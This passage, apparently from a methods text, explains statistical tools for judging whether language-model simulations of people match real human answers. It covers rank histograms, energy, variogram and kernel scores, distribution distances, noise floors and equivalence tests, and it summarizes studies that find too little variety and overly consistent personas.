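Whole sets of answers have no natural order, so a tester can't rank them directly. Meteorologists solve this with a pre-rank, a single number that summarizes an outcome with several parts. *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms* (Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz, 2013) describes the method. The tester computes the pre-rank of the observation and of every member, then ranks the observation's pre-rank among those of the members, breaking ties at random. As long as the rule for computing the pre-rank treats the observation and the members alike, they remain exchangeable, and a matching model still produces a flat histogram.

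The number of yes answers is a suitable pre-rank for the two-question example. For the model that always repeats its answer, with nine members, 17% of the observations fall at each of the two middle ranks and 5% at each end. The plot is dome-shaped because the model's counts vary too much. If the people always gave the same answer to both questions and the model answered them independently, the plot would be U-shaped, with 19% at each end and 2% at each middle rank.

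Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, recommend simple pre-ranks like this one, which depend only on the outcome, because their histograms are easy to interpret. They suggest the mean and variance of the parts, and a measure of how much neighboring parts differ relative to that variance. In a survey, the variance can reveal that a model's respondents tick the same box for every question more often than people do. Comparing neighbors makes sense for the rounds of a repeated game, but the questions in most questionnaires have no meaningful order, so the tester has to choose which pairs to compare. Weather forecasters also use the share of places where rainfall exceeds a threshold. The survey counterpart is the share of questions that a person answers with the most extreme option.

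Older pre-ranks compare each outcome with all the others:

- The average rank sorts the members and the observation separately on each question and averages each one's ranks.
- Band depth measures how central an outcome is. On each question, it counts the pairs of outcomes whose values enclose the given one, and it averages these counts.
- The minimum spanning tree is the shortest network of lines that connects a set of points. The pre-rank of an outcome is the length of this network with that outcome left out. Leaving out an outlier shortens the network a lot, so outliers get low pre-ranks.

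Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found these typical shapes:

| Fault in the model | Average rank | Band depth |
|---|---|---|
| Too little spread | U shape | Too many low ranks |
| Too much spread | Dome | Too many high ranks |
| The same bias on every part | Slope | Too many low ranks |
| Correlations too weak | U shape | U shape |
| Correlations too strong | Dome | Dome |

The average rank is sensitive to correlations because ranks that rise and fall together don't cancel out in the average. Suppose each person gives the same answer to all five questions, while the members answer each one independently. With 19 members, the average rank has a variance of about 31 for the person and about 7 for each member, so the person lands at the ends of the histogram too often. Too little spread in the members' answers has the same effect, so a tester should check each question separately before attributing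 the pattern to correlations.

Every pre-rank misses some errors. A model that is too high on some questions and too low on others can have a flat average-rank histogram, and band depth doesn't show the direction of a bias. The spanning tree is often the most sensitive to wrong correlations but shows less about what is wrong. In one simulation with 15 parts, where the true correlations oscillated around the predicted ones, the average-rank histogram was flat, but the spanning tree detected the error very well. When the true correlations lasted much longer than predicted, the average rank gave the clearest signal and the spanning-tree histogram was almost flat. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues conclude that no single method is best and recommend looking at several.

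Their study of temperature forecasts for Berlin's Tegel airport is a real-world version of the two-question example. Each forecast covered twelve times, from 6 to 72 hours ahead, and the observations covered 823 days. They first corrected the bias and spread at each time separately, which made the twelve individual rank histograms nearly flat. When they drew the forecast errors for the twelve times independently, the average-rank histogram was U-shaped, because real errors persist from one time to the next. Drawing the errors jointly, with their observed correlations, made the average-rank histogram almost flat.

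### The energy score and the variogram score

To compare models by a single number, a tester can use the energy score. It is the CRPS with $y$ and $X$ as lists of answers and the absolute difference replaced by the straight-line distance between lists:

$$\text{ES}(F, y) = \mathbb{E}\lVert X - y\rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - X'\rVert.$$

It is strictly proper for the joint distribution, and small ensembles need the same correction as with the CRPS. The answers need comparable scales, or a question about income in dollars would outweigh one on a five-point scale.

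Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, describe the energy score's ability to detect wrong correlations as "somewhat limited". They propose the variogram score, which compares differences between the parts of an outcome:

$$\text{VS}(F, y) = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\Big(|y_i - y_j|^p - \mathbb{E}|X_i - X_j|^p\Big)^2.$$

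The weights $w_{ij}$ set how much each pair counts, and $p$ is usually 0.5 or 1. For yes-or-no answers, $|y_i - y_j|$ is 0 if the two answers agree and 1 if they differ, so the score checks how often the model's answers agree. If people answer the two questions independently, four models get these average scores:

| Model | Brier score on each question | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|
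| Independent answers (correct) | 0.25 | 0.427 | 0.25 |
| Always the same answer twice | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| Always opposite answers | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| Always yes to both | 0.50 | 0.854 | 0.50 |

The wrong dependence raises the energy score by 17% and doubles the variogram score. But the variogram score is the same for a model that always answers yes to both questions and one that answers yes to both or no to both with equal probability, because each model's two answers always agree. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) notes more generally that adding the same amount to every part of a predicted answer leaves the variogram score unchanged, so the score is proper but not strictly proper. It should only supplement the energy score or the scores for single questions.

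Researchers disagree about how serious the energy score's weakness is. Pinson and Tastu (2013) first raised doubts in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, where they measured the percentage by which a wrong forecast raises the score. Ziel and Berk (2019) repeated this study in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* and got the same pattern. When the true correlation between two quantities was −0.8, a forecast with a correlation of 0.3 raised the energy score by only about 5%. But they argue that the percentage is the wrong measure, because detecting an error depends on how large the average difference between two models' scores is compared with how much that difference varies from case to case. They found that the energy score does comparably well by that standard.

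The two-question example supports them. The model that repeats its answer scores worse than the correct model by 0.073 on the energy score, with a standard deviation of 0.146 from person to person. On the variogram score, the difference is 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each difference is half its standard deviation, so with either score, about 32 people are needed to detect the fault four times out of five. The scores tie exactly only because both differences depend only on whether a person's two answers agree. With more questions, one score can require far fewer people than the other.

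### Simulated publics with too much consistency

The model that always repeats its answer is an extreme case of a fault that Bang and colleagues found in simulated American voters. They used three political surveys with 622 to 1,284 respondents and gave each model every respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The models' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as the real respondents' answers. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in the real ones. Political scientists have held since the 1960s that most citizens form opinions issue by issue and that only the politically engaged hold consistent sets of opinions. The models had in effect given ordinary voters the consistent opinions of the politically engaged.

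GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest figures. It answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, so earlier answers could influence later ones, which may have raised the correlation. The two open models answered each question separately and still had correlations up to 3.2 times the human level. Even after the answers were adjusted so that the totals for every question matched the real ones, correlations across issues on one survey were still 1.5 times the human level for Qwen3.8-27B and 2.4 times for Gemma 4.

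The common remedies, such as a higher temperature or added life stories, reduced the correlations, but mostly by adding noise. Suppose the average answers of different personas on two issues have a correlation of $c$, and a share $R$ of the variance on each issue lies between personas. The rest is random variation each time a persona answers. The correlation between actual answers is then

$$\operatorname{corr}(y_1, y_2) = R\,c.$$

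If $c$ is 0.6 and the human correlation is 0.3, making half of the variance random produces an exact match. The match is spurious because the personas' underlying opinions are as strongly correlated as before.

Asking every persona the same question twice reveals the noise, because the correlation between the two sets of answers is $R$. When real people repeated the survey after ten days, 8.1% of their answers crossed the scale's midpoint. With the common remedies, 15% to 18% of Qwen's answers crossed it.

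Their proposed fix, Latent-Predisposition Personas, gives each simulated person lasting differences from others in the same party. It has three steps:

1. The prompt states how closely the person follows politics, how important six basic values are to them, and on which issues they are more liberal or conservative than people with similar politics. These traits are drawn at random, and people who follow politics less get more deviations.
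2. The answer probabilities are sharpened, as with a very low temperature, so that the persona answers consistently.
3. The probabilities are adjusted until the totals match published survey results, overall or within each party.

When all methods were compared at the same reliability, the new personas had the lowest correlation error (the distance between the simulated and real tables of correlations) in all six combinations of survey and open model. Before reliability was matched, their error on the ten-day survey with Qwen was 1.68, while seven alternatives scored between 1.46 and 1.87. Two samples of real people differ by 1.10. But the new personas reached 95% of human reliability, and the alternatives were far less consistent than people. Bang and colleagues therefore varied the sharpening and compared all methods at 90% of human reliability. On the same survey and model, the new personas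 then had an error of 1.65 and the best alternative 2.15. Adding hobbies and daily routines instead of political traits gave an error of 2.10, so longer prompts don't explain the gain.

The method needs published results for the target population and a prompt that names every issue, and it has been tested only on American political surveys. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers could not be sharpened, and when the totals were matched within each party, an alternative did better (1.91 against 2.22). The personas also overreact to persuasion. News-style messages moved real people's opinions by 0.10 standard deviations on average, but moved the new Qwen personas' opinions by 0.39 to 0.48.

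### Coverage and uniformity

With dozens of questions, a tester can also treat each person's answers as a point in space and check whether the simulated points lie where the human points do. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with a 44-question personality test in *The Chameleon's Limit*. They gave eight models 1,144 invented personas with 26 attributes each, and compared the models' answers with those of 2,058 Americans from the Twin-2K-500 dataset. They call the loss of differences between personas "persona collapse".

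Coverage measures how much of the human region the personas reach. Each human point $h_j$ gets a neighborhood that extends to its $k$-th nearest human neighbor, at distance $r_j$. Coverage is the share of the $N$ neighborhoods that contain at least one persona:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\text{distance from } h_j \text{ to the nearest persona} \le r_j\}.$$

One persona is enough to fill a neighborhood, so a model could put most personas in the center, scatter a few elsewhere and still score well. Uniformity addresses this with the Hopkins statistic. The tester picks some personas and equally many random locations in the region the personas span, and measures the distance from each to the nearest other persona. If these distances add up to $A$ for the random locations and $B$ for the personas, then

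$$H = \frac{A}{A + B}.$$

Randomly scattered points give about 0.5. If the personas form tight clusters, $B$ is small and $H$ approaches 1.

The real respondents had an $H$ of 0.57. Seven of the eight models were more clustered, with values from 0.65 to 0.91. Coverage across all eight ranged from 0.06 to 0.80. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model fine-tuned to play literary characters, was the most clustered and chose the middle option for 84% of its answers. MiniMax-M2-Her, another role-play model, had an $H$ of 0.50. Its answers were also more varied than people's by a third measure, which estimates the number of independent directions in which the points vary. But its coverage was 0.06, so nearly all of this variety lay outside the human region. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 closed little of the gap for any model.

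Some of the clustering may come from the personas. Their profiles set each personality trait to low, neutral or high, whereas real people vary continuously, and the profiles weren't chosen to represent the 2,058 Americans. But the models also exaggerated the differences between these levels. In Qwen3-32B, personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by 13.7 standard deviations on average, while typical differences between groups of people are 0.1 to 0.5. The study included no frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

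A model's answers can vary too little and also have the wrong average, and the second error can be much larger. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) placed the answers of models and of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents in a space of ten basic values. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the respondents of any country. But about 92% of the distance between models and people came from a difference between their averages, which more variety alone would not correct.

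### Turning free text into something testable

Many simulated people write text instead of ticking boxes, and text has no natural order from low to high. But a pre-rank can be any function that turns an outcome into a number, and Allen and colleagues point out that the outcome need not be numerical. A tester can count the words or questions in a customer's complaint, or have a classifier rate its anger from 0 to 10, and then use the ordinary rank histogram or the CRPS. The tester can also sort the texts into categories, such as complaints about price and complaints about delivery, and use a Brier score.

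Xiao and colleagues also had each persona introduce itself three times. A keyword search found the assigned gender in 89% of the introductions and the country in 86%, but age in only 30% and social class in 23%. These rates show which attributes the personas often leave out, but not whether the personas differ from real people, because the study had no human introductions for comparison and people may seldom mention their class either.

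An embedding keeps more of the text. It is a list of numbers that a separate model computes so that similar texts get nearby lists. To score embeddings, a tester can generalize the energy score by replacing its distance with another measure of dissimilarity $\rho$:

$$S(P, y) = \mathbb{E}\,\rho(X, y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\rho(X, X').$$

This is a kernel score. Leban gives the condition under which it is proper: $\rho$ must be symmetric, and for any outcomes $z_i$ and any weights $a_i$ that add up to zero, $\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\,\rho(z_i, z_j)$ must not be positive. If $k$ is a suitable similarity measure that equals 1 for identical texts, such as the Gaussian kernel below, the tester can set $\rho = 1 - k$. Up to a constant, the score becomes

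$$S(P, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X, X') - \mathbb{E}\,k(X, y).$$

A model scores well if its texts resemble what people wrote without resembling one another too much. Several familiar scores are kernel scores. If $k$ is 1 for texts in the same category and 0 otherwise, the score is half the Brier score, apart from a constant. The variogram score is another, as *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) points out.

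A common choice for embeddings $e(x)$ is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x, y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert e(x) - e(y)\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right),$$

where $h$ sets how close two texts must be to count as similar. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) calls the resulting score the maximum mean discrepancy score. Cosine similarity, the usual way to compare embeddings, is less suitable. For embeddings of length 1, one minus the cosine is half the squared distance, and a kernel score based on squared distance checks only whether the average embedding is right. Two very different collections of texts can have the same average.

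### Results that depend on the chosen feature

The obvious objection is that the tester decides what counts as a difference. Suppose half of the people in a game write that they will share the money and half that they will keep it, and a model always writes that it will share. Its average kernel score exceeds the minimum by

$$0.25\,(1 - k),$$

where $k$ is the similarity between the two messages. If the kernel treats them as completely different, the excess is 0.25. If the embedding reacts mainly to the topic and gives a similarity of 0.9, the excess is 0.025, and a total collapse looks like a small flaw. An embedding that reacts mainly to style has the opposite problem, since it may fail a model with the right mix of decisions because its messages are too polite.

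Results from real models also change with the task and the measure. CoSER-Llama-8B, the most clustered model on the personality test, used the answer scale most evenly on 131 moral dilemmas. MiniMax-M2-Her's self-introductions were the most varied by the embedding measure, but only 17% of the variation in their linguistic features was between personas, so most of the variety was random differences between texts by the same persona.

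Using several features helps if the tester chooses them before seeing the results and bases the choice on the simulation's purpose. Pic, Dombry and colleagues similarly recommend comparing forecasts with several scores, because a proper score isn't necessarily informative (*Proper scoring rules for multivariate probabilistic forecasts based on aggregation and transformation*, 2025). For the game messages, the tester might choose the stated decision, the length and one embedding. Testing each of the three at a level of about 1.7% keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

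The tester can use human texts to check whether a feature, such as an embedding, is useful. The tester first scores one half of the human messages against the other half to see how large a difference chance produces, then removes from one half every message about keeping the money and scores the halves again. If the score hardly changes, the embedding can't detect the collapse that matters here. No list of features is complete, however, so a model that passes on all of them may still differ from people in a way that nobody measured.

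## Comparing whole distributions when many people answered the same question

When hundreds of people have answered the same question, a tester can directly measure how far the model's distribution $P_M$ is from the human distribution $P_H$. Few studies do this. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 empirical papers that supported using language models in place of people. Of these, 35 checked only averages or similar group-level figures, 11 compared distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each person's own answers.

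### Distances between two distributions

The total variation distance, which Meister and colleagues used to compare elicitation methods, is

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y \big|P_M(y) - P_H(y)\big|.$$

The total variation distance is the smallest share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the human distribution exactly. For a yes-or-no question, it is the difference between the model's and the humans' shares of yes answers.

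The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios of probabilities instead of differences, and it has two directions:

$$\text{KL}(P_H \,\|\, P_M) = \sum_y P_H(y)\log\frac{P_H(y)}{P_M(y)}, \qquad \text{KL}(P_M \,\|\, P_H) = \sum_y P_M(y)\log\frac{P_M(y)}{P_H(y)}.$$

Like the log score, $\text{KL}(P_H \,\|\, P_M)$ averages over the answers people give, so it is infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people do. $\text{KL}(P_M \,\|\, P_H)$ averages over the model's answers, so it is large when the model often gives answers that are rare among people, but it penalizes missing answers only lightly. If 70% of people answer yes and the model always does, $\text{KL}(P_H \,\|\, P_M)$ is infinite but $\text{KL}(P_M \,\|\, P_H)$ is only 0.36. A reported KL divergence is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states its direction.

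The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart the answers are. With equally many answers from people and from the model, the tester sorts both sets, pairs the lowest with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest and so on, and averages the distances within pairs. In terms of the cumulative distributions,

$$W_1 = \int \big|F_M(z) - F_H(z)\big|\,dz.$$

In the giving example, the narrow model's Wasserstein distance from the people is 0.125 and the constant model's is 0.25.

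Suppose that 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of people choose the points 1 to 5 on a scale. Four models that depart from this distribution get the following results:

| Model's error | TV | KL(human ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ human) | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% of all answers move from 5 to 4 | 0.08 | 0.094 | 0.062 | 0.08 |
| 8% of all answers move from 5 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.102 | 0.074 | 0.32 |
| All answers at 5 move to 4 | 0.10 | infinite | 0.122 | 0.10 |
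| Every answer is 3 | 0.60 | infinite | 0.916 | 0.80 |

Moving answers to the opposite end of the scale is a much worse error than moving them to the next point, but only the Wasserstein distance reflects this clearly. Total variation and KL ignore the order of the five points, so they suit unordered options like magazines and newspapers, where the Wasserstein distance has no meaning. $\text{KL}(P_H \,\|\, P_M)$ is sensitive to rare answers, so it jumps from 0.094 to infinity when the model's last 2% of answers leave point 5. The Wasserstein distance barely changes, which is a drawback if the simulation is supposed to find the few people with extreme views.

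The Wasserstein distance treats the points on a scale as equally spaced, and a tester has to divide it by the width of the scale before comparing a five-point question with a ten-point one. Total variation doesn't work on exact amounts of money, because two groups may hardly ever name the same amount to the cent, which puts the distance between them close to 1. The tester has to sort the amounts into bins first, and the result depends on the bins.

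### The noise floor

Two groups of people from the same population don't give identical answers either. Suppose the population splits 50/50 on a question and two researchers ask 100 people each. The difference between their results has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{100} + \frac{0.25}{100}} = 0.071,$$

and the average size of a normally distributed difference is about 0.8 times its standard deviation. The two surveys therefore differ by 5.6 percentage points on average. A model that is 5.6 points away from one of them is as close to it as another survey would be. Zero distance is the wrong target, because a model can reach it only by reproducing the accidents of one particular sample. A distance well below the noise floor on many questions suggests that the model has seen the data.

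The floor depends on the number of people and options. For a 50/50 question, it falls to 1.8 points with 1,000 people in each group. With 100 people in each group, the total variation distance between two human samples averages 0.11 for five equally popular options and 0.17 for ten. A distance of 0.15 can therefore be a clear failure on one question but no larger than the usual distance between two human samples on another. If the tester knows the model's distribution exactly, for example from token probabilities, only the human sample adds noise, and the floor for a 50/50 question with 100 people is 4.0 points.

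A tester can estimate the floor by repeatedly drawing two random samples, with replacement, from the recorded human answers and measuring the distance between them. Splitting the data in half also works, but each sample is then half as large, so the estimated floor is higher.

### A scale from an uninformed guess to another human sample

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, build the noise floor into their score:

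$$S = 100\;\frac{D_{\text{reference}} - D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{reference}} - D_{\text{human}}}.$$

Each $D$ is an average Wasserstein distance from the human data. $D_{\text{reference}}$ is the distance for an uninformed guess, such as choosing at random among the permitted actions, and $D_{\text{human}}$ is the expected distance between two resampled human datasets of the original size. A score of 0 means the model is no closer to the human data than the uninformed guess, and 100 means it is as close as another human sample would typically be.

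Suppose 70 of 100 people answer yes. A fifty-fifty guess is off by 20 percentage points, and two human samples of this size differ by 5.2 points on average. A model that answers yes 60% of the time then scores 67, and the majority model scores −67. A model that answers yes exactly 70% of the time scores 135, because scores are not capped. With unlimited simulated answers, a model that matches the true population share would average about 110, because only the human sample would contain sampling noise.

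Na and colleagues applied the scale to three kinds of games. In the public-goods game, players decide how much of their money to put into a common pot that pays a return to everyone. In the bargaining game, three players trade chips whose values differ from player to player. In the 11–20 game, two players each request an amount of money in that range and receive it, and a player who requests exactly one less than the other gets a bonus. One language model read records of earlier human players and rated features of their behavior from 0 to 10. A second model then played the games with these ratings and the evidence for them in its prompt. The researchers used one set of experiments to choose the most useful features, then tested those features on new participants under new rules.

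| Game | No description of the player | Best general-purpose personas | All features | Best single feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods (250 games) | −1.0 | 18.6 | 62.5 | 65.5 |
| Bargaining (48 games) | 40.5 | 50.8 | 53.1 | 77.5 |
| 11–20 (884 payoff rules) | 12.2 | 37.1 | 70.8 | 73.5 |

In the public-goods games, the best single feature was how sharply a player cuts contributions after others behave badly. Without any description, the simulation was no better than the uninformed guess. The scores are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 37.6 to 68.1 for the score of 65.5.

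The result for the 11–20 game also depends on pooling different games. Na and colleagues compared the distributions within eleven groups of games. The games in each group shared a type of bonus rule but had many different payoffs. When they compared each simulated request with human choices under the same payoffs, the simulation without any description did better than those with one feature or all of them. Adding one feature had improved the overall mix of requests but not the match between requests and payoffs.

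### Testing for a match

An ordinary significance test can fail to find a difference between a model and people simply because it has too little data, so finding no difference doesn't show that the model matches. If 50% of people's answers and 70% of the model's are yes, a test comparing 20 people with 20 model answers misses the difference about three times out of four. The less data a researcher collects, the more likely a bad model is to pass. With 100,000 answers on each side, the test would reject a model that is off by a single percentage point, even though an error that small hardly matters for most purposes.

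An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses a margin $\varepsilon$, the largest difference that would still be acceptable, and assumes that the real difference is at least that large. The model passes only if the data refute this assumption in both directions. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within the margin:

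$$\big[\,d - 1.645\,s,\; d + 1.645\,s\,\big] \subseteq [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon],$$

where $d$ is the observed difference and $s$ its standard error. Scarce data now count against the model. If 100 people and 100 model answers both split exactly 50/50, the interval is ±11.6 points, and the model fails a test with a margin of 10 points. It takes about 430 answers on each side for a truly matching model to pass four times out of five.

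Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick one that gives the verdict they want. They should base it on how the simulation will be used, for example on how large an error would have to be to change a decision.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran such tests on twelve open-weight models playing economic games. Besides public goods, these included the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects it, and the dictator game, in which the other player has no say. There were 30 runs per model in the repeated games and six runs of 50 games each in the one-shot games, though one model completed too few public-goods runs to count. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the results don't cover frontier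 models. Bin Tareaf deposited the margins publicly about three hours before the first run.

| Behavior | Human average | Margin | Equivalent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-goods contribution, round 1 | 0.50 | ±0.10 | 8 of 11 |
| Public-goods contribution, round 10 | 0.15 | ±0.10 | 0 of 11 |
| Ultimatum offer | 0.40 | ±0.05 | 1 of 12 |
| Dictator giving | 0.28 | ±0.05 | 0 of 12 |

People start by contributing about half of their money and then contribute less and less. Seven of the eleven models ended up contributing more than at the start, three didn't change, and one contributed less. The contributions of a simple program that contributes when others do fell from 0.48 to 0.07, so the human pattern isn't hard to produce.

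These tests compare averages, so a model can pass them without showing any of the variety in human behavior. Qwen3-14B's average contribution in round 1 was 0.50 in every run, to two decimal places. The tests also treat the human average as exact, although it comes from a limited number of experiments. A stricter version would apply the same logic to the whole distribution by requiring an upper confidence limit for the Wasserstein distance to be below a margin.

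Bin Tareaf compared whole distributions for the 11–20 game. Qwen3-32B came closest to the published human choices, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.062 as a share of the scale's width, so its requests would have to move by about half a point on average to match them. The distances for the other models with results ranged from 0.166 to 0.637. But Qwen3-32B was furthest below people in the first round of the public-goods game, where it contributed 0.15. A match in one game is poor evidence of a match in another, or even under another version of the same prompt. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points.

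### Right effects, wrong distributions

Researchers often use simulated people to predict whether a treatment will have an effect, and models can do this fairly well even when their distributions are wrong. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) repeated nine experiments on business decisions, such as how much stock to order or what to bid in an auction. They used eleven models: DeepSeek-V3, three GPT models up to GPT-4, three Llama models and four Qwen models. The human data came from a large replication project in which several sites had run each experiment.

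A model counted as reproducing an effect if its answers showed the effect in the same direction at $p < 0.01$. Some of the nine experiments tested two hypotheses, which made 13 in total. The models succeeded in 94 of the 143 combinations of model and hypothesis. The versions of Qwen 2.5 with 32 and 72 billion parameters each reproduced seven experiments in full, while the smallest Llama model reproduced only one. The models failed most often in experiments where several simulated people had to interpret one another's behavior.

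The Wasserstein distances showed that all eleven models differed substantially from the human distributions, including the models that reproduced the most effects. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference in standard deviation accounted for more than 70% of the distance in four of the nine experiments. In one of these, people decided how much of a high-profit product to order. Their orders covered a wide range, but even the strongest models kept choosing the same few quantities.

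A test for an effect can't detect that a model's answers vary too little, and the low variation even helps the model pass. Suppose a treatment raises average giving by 0.1 both among the people and in the narrow model from the giving example. The model's standard deviation is half the people's, so its effect becomes significant with a quarter as many participants.

The test also doesn't check the size of an effect. In a forecasting experiment, participants saw past demand and predicted the next value. The researchers measured how strongly each new forecast responded to the latest error, where 0 means not at all. The best response was 0 when demand was stable and 0.94 when it was unstable. People averaged 0.59 and 0.89, so they overreacted when demand was stable and slightly underreacted when it was unstable. GPT-4 averaged 0.16 and 0.33. The test counts this as a successful replication because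 GPT-4 also overreacted in the first case and underreacted in the second, but someone who used GPT-4 to simulate forecasters in an unstable market would get forecasts that move far too little.

### Questions that divide people

The lack of variety matters most where people disagree. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, for example an empathetic one and a detached one. For each dilemma, ten people chose the better action. The researchers then asked 25 models for advice, 20 times each at temperature 1, and told them to commit to one action. Another model sorted the free-text replies into the two actions.

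The researchers measured the absolute difference between the human and model shares, which for two options is the total variation distance. Where people were evenly divided, many models had a gap close to 50 percentage points, the largest possible for an even split. In these cases, a single model gave the same advice more than 91% of the time on average. Asking different models helped only a little. When the researchers took one reply from each of ten models from different families, at least 83% agreed on average, however divided people were.

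Small samples can't explain gaps of this size. If the population splits 50/50 on a dilemma, ten people and 20 replies from a model that matches the population would differ by about 15 points on average. But samples this small do make it harder to tell divided cases from undivided ones. If 70% of the population prefers one action, ten people will still split five to five about one time in ten.

Arithmetic also partly explains the shape of the result. A model that always gives the majority's advice has a gap of 50 points when people are evenly split, 30 when they split 70/30, and 0 when they agree, even if it can predict each split exactly. The pattern therefore shows that the models settle on one answer, but not whether they can predict that people disagree. When people did agree, some frontier models still recommended the opposite action in 15–20% of cases, which following the majority can't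 explain.

Taubenfeld and colleagues warn that an assistant may push millions of users in the same direction on questions without an agreed answer, but they don't argue that it should draw its advice at random from the population's views.

### Spread and shape

With more than two options, a distribution can be wrong in ways that its average and standard deviation don't show. Ahn and colleagues separate these errors with a version of the Wasserstein distance that averages the squared distances between the sorted pairs of answers. It splits exactly into three parts:

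$$W_2^2 = \underbrace{(\mu_M - \mu_H)^2}_{\text{location}} + \underbrace{(\sigma_M - \sigma_H)^2}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{2\,\sigma_M\sigma_H\,(1 - \rho)}_{\text{shape}}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the sorted model answers and the sorted human answers. This correlation is 1 if the two distributions differ only in mean and spread. The narrow model of giving has a squared distance of 0.021, all of it from spread. The model that gives 0.21 half the time and 0.79 the other half has a squared distance of 0.022, all of it from shape.

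Ahn and colleagues applied this to answers generated in earlier studies or by models those studies had released. In each case, the model predicted a real person's answers from a description of that person. In the Megastudy, Peng and colleagues ran new experiments with the people from Twin-2K-500. SocSci210 collects 210 social science experiments, and ANES is an American election survey. The table gives the median over the questions in each dataset. Because each median is computed separately, the three shares don't add up to 100%.

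| Dataset and model | Questions | Model's SD / human SD | Location | Spread | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocSci210, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 528 | 0.49 | 22% | 37% | 29% |
| Megastudy, GPT-4.1 | 133 | 0.63 | 17% | 36% | 33% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 49 | 0.58 | 37% | 26% | 32% |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 4 | 0.99 | 40% | 4% | 60% |

The 60% figure for ANES comes from four questions and has a confidence interval of 32% to 89%, so the figure of about 30% is better supported. The first three models ran at temperature 0, which accounts for an unknown part of their missing spread.

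Some loss of shape is unavoidable when answers shrink toward the middle of a coarse scale. To allow for this, Ahn and colleagues rescaled the human answers to each question to match the model's mean and spread, then rounded them back to the scale. In the Megastudy, the skewness of these narrowed answers had a correlation of 0.75 with the skewness of the original answers across questions, compared with 0.40 for GPT-4.1's answers. In SocSci210, the correlation was 0.63 for the narrowed answers and −0.03 for the model's, so the skewness of the model's answers there was essentially unrelated to that of the human answers.

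A developer can shift and stretch a model's answers until their mean and standard deviation match the human ones, but this leaves $\rho$ unchanged. It can also increase the shape error, because the formula multiplies $1 - \rho$ by the model's standard deviation. For a question with the Megastudy's typical values, stretching the answers to the human spread would multiply the shape error by about 1.6 (1/0.63). The shape error would then be the only error left, and it would have grown from a third of the original squared distance to about half.

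More spread can also come with a less accurate average. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, its typical spread in the Megastudy rose from 63% to 93% of the human value, but the average error of its mean answers rose from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale.

Models' answers don't always vary less than people's. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built digital twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household survey. A digital twin is a model that has detailed information about one real person and answers as that person would. The researchers tested the twins on 183 questions they had held back. They tried 60 configurations, varying the model, the amount and format of the information, and whether the model reasoned before answering. The average ratio of the twins' standard deviation to the people's was 0.99 for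 Qwen 3, 0.88 for Gemma 4 and 1.07 for Ministral 3. In the Megastudy, by contrast, Peng and colleagues had found too little variance in 154 of 164 outcomes.

The amount of information about each person is unlikely to explain the difference, since the ratio was already 0.98 with basic demographics alone. The kind of question may matter more. Most of the German questions concern work, housing, migration, income and similar circumstances, and fewer than 4% concern attitudes, values or personality. These circumstances differ widely between people, and a model can often infer them from someone's age, job and family. An average ratio near 1 can also result from errors in opposite directions that cancel out. If the model's answers have half the human spread on one question and 1.5 times the human spread on another, the average ratio is 1.

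None of these distances depends on which simulated person gave which answer. If a tester shuffled a model's answers to a question among its digital twins, the distribution would stay the same, but the twins would no longer resemble the people they represent. Testers can check for this resemblance separately by correlating the twins' answers to each question with those of their human counterparts. In the German survey, this correlation averaged 0.59 in the best configuration. In the Megastudy, Peng and colleagues found an average of about 0.20.

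## Policies that act over time: simulated drivers and players

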